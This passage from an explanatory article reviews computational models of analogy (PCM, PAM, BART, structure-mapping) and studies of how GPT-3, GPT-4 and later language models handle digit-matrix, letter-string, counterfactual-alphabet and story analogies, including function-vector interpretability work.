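People did better when the two cars faced the same way, when the answer showed a whole part instead of an arbitrary piece, and when the part was visible in the picture of the car. Only PCM showed all three effects.

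The Relation Network's score was little evidence that it could draw analogies, because it gave exactly the same answers when Ichien and colleagues removed the pictures of the whole cars. It had learned to pick the part that looked most like the first part, which was often correct but did not require analogy.

A harder test made this shortcut less useful. Students saw two coloured markers on one car and dragged matching markers to the corresponding places on another. The cars were about 317 pixels wide. With its best settings, PCM placed its markers about 18 pixels from the students' average position when the cars faced the same way and about 28 pixels away when they faced different ways. The Relation Network's lowest average distances were 37 and 63 pixels.

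PCM arguably had an advantage because it had learned the names and boundaries of the parts the problems were about. Ichien and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the Relation Network PCM's descriptions of the pictures. The network stopped using the shortcut, but its accuracy did not improve, so good descriptions of parts were not enough by themselves, at least for this network. The study used only cars, and PCM would need new training to recognise the parts of anything else.

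### Gentner's rival account

The main alternative to this view of analogy is structure-mapping theory, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983. As *Neural Analogical Matching* (2020) explains, the theory treats each side of an analogy as a set of logical statements, such as "the sun is hotter than the planet". A good mapping lines up the structure of those statements. Gentner also gave special importance to higher-order relations, which link whole statements to each other. For example, "causes" is a higher-order relation when it links "the sun attracts the planet" to "the planet revolves around the sun".

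PAM has no higher-order relations, because its networks connect only pairs of concepts. To see whether that mattered, Lu and colleagues simulated a 1986 experiment by Gentner and Cecile Toupin, in which children acted out a story with toy animals and then repeated it with different ones. In one version, a seal was jealous of a friend's new playmate, and the story ended with a moral about jealousy. In the other, the seal was strong instead of jealous, and there was no moral. Children did better with the jealous seal, and the older ones benefited more. Gentner and Toupin thought the jealousy helped because it gave the events a cause, which tied the story together.

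PAM reproduced this pattern without any information about causes. Its two versions of the story differed only in the extra keyword "jealous", which two text-analysis programs had picked out. To represent younger children, Lu and colleagues doubled α, which gave more weight to the animals' resemblance to each other. A more connected story might therefore help for simpler reasons than Gentner supposed. But this is one experiment, and PAM matched only the general pattern of the results. Lu and colleagues left open whether people need higher-order relations for mapping.

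Linford, Ichien and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Semantic Representations on Analogical Mapping with Transitive Relations*, tested a different prediction: if only structure matters, problems with the same logical form should be equally hard. They gave 534 people three kinds of triplet, each forming a simple chain. People solved 77 per cent of those about order ("second : minute : hour"), 69 per cent of those about categories, and 48 per cent of those about causes ("nuts : allergy : rash").

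Linford and colleagues concluded that the meaning of a relation affects how well people map it. A supporter of Gentner could answer that people may have struggled to work out the causal relations, and that mapping was no harder once they had. The experiment does not separate these two steps. The results don't clearly favor models like PAM either, since the vector-based models also did worse than people on some of the relations.

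Structure-mapping handles the general's landmines more easily than PAM because it allows each element at most one partner, so an element can be left unmatched. PAM has to match every element, though Lu and colleagues proposed adding a "no match" option. Structure-mapping also produces inferences about the target as part of the mapping. PAM produces only a list of matches, so it would need a further step to turn "the commander divides the army" into "the doctor divides the rays".

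However, structure-mapping does not explain where its logical statements come from. Programs based on it have also tended to use measures of similarity between relations that *Similarity of Semantic Relations* calls "somewhat rudimentary", because researchers had concentrated on the mapping as a whole. Measuring that similarity is the part of the problem that BART handles best.

### Where the relations come from

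The old complaint about hand-made descriptions also partly applies to BART, because researchers chose its relations and labelled the examples. Lu and colleagues replied that schools also give children labelled examples of some relations, such as opposites and synonyms. They accepted that people must learn many other relations with much less help, and that BART does not explain how.

BART can describe a word pair as a mixture of relations it already knows, even if none fits exactly. PAM's results on Turney's analogies support this, because BART had not been trained on any of the word pairs in them. However, Lu and colleagues said that BART would need a much broader set of relations to handle analogies based on very specific ones, such as "one : five :: soloist : quintet".

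Another concern is that Word2vec may already have done much of the learning. Lu and colleagues agreed that the vectors contain some relational information, and treated the news articles as a stand-in for the years of language a person hears. BART's lead over plain subtraction shows that it adds something to the vectors, but it cannot add information that was never in the words. Word vectors reflect what is generally true, such as that people read books, but not that the dog chased the cat in one particular story, so PAM has to get that from the structure of the sentence.

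People also learn relations by looking, without words. Lu has studied this with A. J. Lee and Holyoak, using relational categories, whose members share a relation but may otherwise look different. Their 2023 conference paper used the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, a set of puzzles made from meaningless flat shapes. *Enhancing visuospatial mapping in relational category learning* (Lee, Holyoak and Lu, 2025) examined the role of mapping in this kind of learning. In BART and PAM, mapping comes after relation learning, but people looking at unfamiliar shapes may discover a relation partly by working out which shape in one picture corresponds to which in another.

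## Testing large language models on analogies

Before studying GPT-3, Lu's group had been comparing its own models of analogy with commercial AI. Holyoak said the group's model was the best at analogy problems until December 2022, according to Ober's *GPT-3 can reason about as well as a college student*, a 2023 UCLA press release. Webb then tried a new version of GPT-3, which was as good or better. Webb, Holyoak and Lu submitted a paper about it to *Nature Human Behaviour* the same month.

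### The 2023 study

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023), in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, compared GPT-3 with people on four kinds of problem.

| Task | What the solver does | People tested | GPT-3's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit Matrices | Completes a grid of numbers | 40 UCLA students | Better than the average student |
| Letter strings | Applies a change in one row of letters to another row | 57 UCLA students | Better than the average student |
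| Verbal analogies | Completes problems such as "love : hate :: rich : ?" | 57 people online, plus results from older studies | About as good as people, or better |
| Stories | Picks the story with the same causes and effects as another | 54 UCLA students | Worse than the students |

Webb and colleagues invented the Digit Matrices for the study, so GPT-3 could not have seen the answers. They modelled them on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known reasoning test made of shapes. Here is one of the problems:

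| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 7 1 | 8 9 | 6 3 |
| 6 9 | 7 3 | 5 1 |
| 5 3 | 6 1 | ? |

The first digit falls by one with each step down a column, so the missing cell starts with 4. The second digits in every row are 1, 9 and 3 in some order, and the bottom row lacks a 9, so the answer is 4 9.

GPT-3 solved 80 per cent of these problems and the students averaged just under 60 per cent, although the best student solved them all. The text format made one part of the task easier, because the digits come already separated, whereas people taking Raven's test have to pick out shapes, sizes and shading. Students made about as many errors on the digits as other people had made on the shapes, which suggests that most of the difficulty is in finding the rules.

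In a letter-string problem, "a b c d" might become "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way, to "i j k m". Harder versions double the letters, reverse their order or put an "x" between them. GPT-3 beat the students mainly on the easiest problems. It did worse when Webb and colleagues left out the opening line, "Let's try to complete the pattern".

GPT-3 was weakest on the stories, an important weakness because stories are closer than grids of digits to the analogies people use in life. Its odds of choosing the matching story were 0.37 times the students'. For example, if students chose correctly nine times for every mistake, GPT-3 would do so about three times. When the matching story had different characters and a different setting, GPT-3 was not reliably better than guessing. Of the 54 students, 15 got every story right. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 in an early test.

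Webb and colleagues also gave GPT-3 the radiation problem. Given the problem alone, GPT-3 proposed injecting a source of radiation into the tumour. Given the story of the general and the fortress first, it produced the intended solution. When the researchers added two unrelated stories, it proposed the injection again, but it produced the intended solution after they told it to consider the earlier stories, a hint that many people also need. The puzzle is famous, so the answer was probably in GPT-3's training data, though GPT-3 did not give that answer when it had only the problem.

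GPT-3 failed at a physical problem taken from a study of children. The task was to move gumballs into an out-of-reach bowl using things such as a walking cane and a cardboard tube. Children were more likely to find a solution after hearing a similar story about a genie and some jewels. GPT-3 could match the main parts of the story to the problem, but most of its plans were long and gave no workable way to move the gumballs. Webb and colleagues concluded that it could map an analogy but lacked physical understanding.

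They also noted that GPT-3 had no lasting memory of the problems it had worked on. It returned to its first answer to the radiation problem once the general's story was no longer in its input, whereas people can draw on a story they heard years ago. GPT-3 had also learned from far more human-written text than anyone could read, and that text was full of analogies. Webb and colleagues therefore called its analogical ability "fundamentally parasitic on natural human intelligence".

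In the UCLA release, Lu said that GPT-3 did about as well as people and, surprisingly, "made similar mistakes as well". That is a fair description of the letter-string results, where GPT-3's scores and the students' had a correlation of 0.70 across problem types, but on the Digit Matrices the correlation was only 0.39. She also said that language models are just trying to predict words, "so we're surprised they can do reasoning", and that the technology had taken "a big jump" in two years. In these comments she did not discuss the risks of AI or how to regulate it.

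### The dispute over altered alphabets

Websites discuss letter-string puzzles, and the ordinary alphabet appears often in GPT-3's training text, so the model might have solved the problems by following familiar sequences. Researchers can test this with a counterfactual task, which changes one of the usual assumptions of a familiar problem. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) introduced the term and included arithmetic in base 9 among its examples. A model that has learned a general method should do about as well on the altered version as on the original.

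In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) shuffled the alphabet and printed the new order, which began "x y l k w b f z t n j r q a", above each problem. They also changed letters by two places instead of one. In this alphabet "x y l k" becomes "x y l b", because b is two places after k, and "t n j r" should become "t n j a". GPT-3 got fewer than 10 per cent right on four of the six types of problem. It did well only at removing a repeated letter and at sorting, which require no new letters. The 121 students tested at the University of Washington did about as well on the new problems as on the originals, although Webb had expected people to find the new ones much harder too.

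Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a broader set of tests in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Some of their alphabets had two to 20 letters out of place, and others consisted of symbols. They also altered the Digit Matrices by moving the blank cell or replacing the digits with symbols.

| | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest letter strings, all alphabets | 75% | 45% |
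| Digit Matrices, original | 72% | 81% |
| Digit Matrices, blank in a random cell | 77% | 48% |
| Digit Matrices, symbols for digits | 70% | 79% |

People's scores on the simplest letter strings stayed fairly steady across alphabets, while the models' scores fell sharply. Both people and models did badly on the hardest letter strings, with people at 26 per cent and GPT-4 at 20 per cent.

The matrix results are mixed. Replacing the digits barely changed GPT-4's score, which is hard to explain if it was only recalling familiar runs of numbers. Moving the blank lowered its score by 33 points, even though it could say where the blank was every time in a separate check. GPT-4 may have done so much better with the original layout because the blank came last, which made the answer the next piece of text, and that is what a language model learns to predict.

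Lewis and Mitchell also noticed an order effect in the 2023 story data. GPT-4 chose correctly for 16 of 18 stories when the right answer came first, but for only 11 when it came second. They found the effect again in their own tests of GPT-4, but not in people. This part of the 2023 study is hard to interpret because it used only 18 stories, all published long before. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) raises both problems, but it also found that better prompts improved models' scores, which memory of the answers would not easily explain.

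### The reply about counting

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) argued that the models had failed on altered alphabets because they could not count well. To move two places along an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver first has to work out where a letter is in it. GPT-4 correctly gave the distance between two letters only 10.8 per cent of the time.

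GPT-4 solved 21.7 per cent of the shuffled-alphabet problems. A version that could write and run computer code did about as well as the people in the study. It used code without being told to, and only to turn letters into position numbers. When Webb and colleagues told this version not to run code, its score fell to 22.5 per cent. GPT-4 did somewhat better when it reasoned in words before answering, but it still scored well below people.

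The drop to 22.5 per cent shows that the code made the difference. The experiment is also good evidence that GPT-4 could find a rule and apply it in an unfamiliar alphabet once it had the letters' positions, which it could not have done just by copying answers in its training data.

This does not show that GPT-4 could solve the problems without the code. The code also turned the strange alphabet into familiar numbers. Webb and colleagues acknowledged that people do not need code to count a list, but pointed out that people also solve new problems by turning them into familiar ones. That is a reasonable defence of the method, though people in these experiments managed with only the printed alphabet.

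Counting probably does not explain every failure on letter strings either. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the letter before or after another one in the altered alphabets, which was all that many of their problems required. The reply also does not address the moved blanks or the order of the stories. Lewis and Mitchell released those results in November 2024, between the reply's first version in April 2024 and its final version.

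Microsoft's cloud-computing business, Azure, supported the 2025 study with a research award. The paper lists Webb's job at Microsoft Research as a competing interest.

### Other models, children and newer results

The version of GPT-3 used in the 2023 study is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the work exactly. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated three of its four tests with Mixtral-8x7B, a model that anyone can download. The 2023 effects held for the Digit Matrices and for an enlarged set of stories, but Mixtral did not beat people on the letter strings. Lewis and Mitchell's participants had also done better than the 2023 students on the simplest letter strings. GPT-3's lead over people on that task therefore looks like the least secure main result.

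Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, gave short letter-string analogies to adults, to children aged seven to nine and to four models. They then presented the same problems in the Greek alphabet and in a made-up alphabet of keyboard symbols.

| | Ordinary alphabet | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
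| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children had less practice with alphabets than the adults, and certainly less than the models, yet changing the alphabet did not affect their performance. Stevenson and colleagues also tested whether the models could find letters in each list. Claude 3.5 named the next and previous items about equally well in all three alphabets, even though its analogy scores fell. This is further evidence that trouble finding letters is only part of the explanation.

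However, the researchers limited each model's answer to 10 tokens (words or parts of words), which left no room to work through a problem, while the children and adults could think before answering. The study shows that these models could not transfer the rules immediately, but it provides little evidence about what they could do with time to reason.

The models had particular trouble with the "previous letter" rule in the symbol alphabet, and small models can struggle with it even in the ordinary alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) used letter strings from the 2023 study to trace how small open models solve them. After two examples, the models mostly managed to change the last letter to the next one in the alphabet. When the first letter had to change to the previous one, a Gemma model got that letter right only 23.6 per cent of the time, though it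 always copied the unchanged third letter correctly.

The best recent models no longer have much trouble with shuffled alphabets. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, November 2026) tested five models on the problems from the 2025 reply. GPT-5.4 solved 99.2 per cent of the problems with one-place changes and 97.3 per cent of those with two-place changes. On the two-place problems, Kimi-K3 scored 85.3 per cent and GLM-5.3 only 29.5 per cent, while people in the 2025 study had averaged 51.5 per cent.

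GPT-5.4 scored 89.3 per cent on the one-place problems at its lowest reasoning setting, 10 points lower than at its highest. This is consistent with the idea that the older models had identified the rule but could not carry out the steps, although extra reasoning might also help a model identify the rule. All the problems used one shuffled alphabet, so the results may not hold for others. Still, failure on this test is no longer a good argument that language models in general cannot reason by analogy.

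Models still have difficulty with some other analogies. In *ARCANA*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) made 200 puzzles in which coloured squares on a grid stand for real things. In one, ice melts only where it touches hot water, and the total amount of water stays the same. The solver has to work out the rule from a few examples, and it helps to recognise what the squares represent. Undergraduates solved the puzzles reliably. The models did worse, though Chen and colleagues did not test the newest ones. Some puzzles are hard even for people, and only one of six participants solved a puzzle based on Kepler's law that a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

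### Looking inside the models

All of these tests compare answers. In 2023 Webb complained that the researchers were "just doing inputs and getting outputs", because OpenAI did not let outsiders examine GPT-3. In *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-Tuned Function Vectors*, Kang, Wu and Lu (2026) used four much smaller models whose internals anyone can examine. They called the evidence on analogy in language models mixed, and tried to find how such models represent a relation.

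They started with function vectors, using a method that Eric Todd and colleagues had published in 2023. To find the vector for "opposite of", the researchers show a model pairs such as "new : old" and "short : long", followed by a single word to complete. They record the average activity of each attention head, a part of the model that passes information between words. They then shuffle the answers so that the pairs no longer share a relation, and put back the normal activity of one head at a time. The effect of a head is:

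P(right word | shuffled pairs, with the head's normal activity) − P(right word | shuffled pairs)

A large difference means the head carries a lot of information about the relation. The researchers add together the average activity of the top heads, usually about 10, to get the function vector. If they insert this vector while the model processes "rich" without any examples, the model becomes more likely to answer "poor".

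Kang and colleagues then tuned each vector by inserting it, comparing the model's answers with the right ones, and adjusting the vector to reduce the error. The model itself did not change. Some relations had only about 20 word pairs, and 10 of those were enough for tuning. In GPT-J, one of the four models, inserting a tuned vector raised average accuracy on a set of simple relations from 5 to 87 per cent, while the untuned vector raised it to 54 per cent.

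An analogy may depend on a relation that has no vector of its own, so they combined the vectors for 118 relations:

v = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₁₈v₁₁₈

Each v on the right is the tuned vector for one relation, and each w is its weight. For "nose : scent :: antenna : ?", the researchers insert each vector in turn and measure how likely the model then is to produce "scent" after "nose". Relations that make "scent" more likely generally get more weight. A further step, trained on 2,430 other analogies, adjusts the weights, partly because some of the relations overlap. The researchers then insert the combined vector while the model completes "antenna", for which the correct answer is "signal". The list of weights resembles BART's relation vectors, and 79 of the 118 relations come from the inventory that BART learned from.

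Kang and colleagues tested the combined vectors on 40 "far" analogies, whose two halves come from different subjects, and on 374 problems from the SAT (the US college entrance test) and SAT preparation materials. They counted an answer as correct if the right word was among the model's five most likely guesses.

| | Far analogies, before | Far analogies, after | SAT, before | SAT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
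| GPT-2 | 22.5% | 44.5% | 19.8% | 28.6% |
| GPT-J | 42.5% | 61.0% | 33.4% | 49.1% |
| LLaMa-2 | 60.0% | 74.5% | 51.9% | 56.3% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | 57.5% | 74.0% | 52.7% | 58.8% |

All four models improved on both sets. The gains on the far analogies are large but based on few problems. LLaMa-3.1 solved about seven more of the 40, and its score varied by around 10 points either way over five runs. The vectors made little difference on easy analogies, where both LLaMa models did slightly worse.

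Most of LLaMa-3.1's improvement came from the tuning rather than from the 2,430 practice analogies. On the far analogies, it scored between 56 and 62 per cent with untuned vectors, and 72.0 per cent with tuned vectors but without the step that used the practice analogies.

The tuned vectors also made the models' activity match people's judgements of which relations are alike more closely. For GPT-J, the correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.83 on one set of word pairs. This is some of the best evidence from Lu's group that language models contain usable information about relations that does not fully show in their ordinary answers. It does not establish that the models combine relations this way without an inserted vector, or that much larger models solve analogies the same way.
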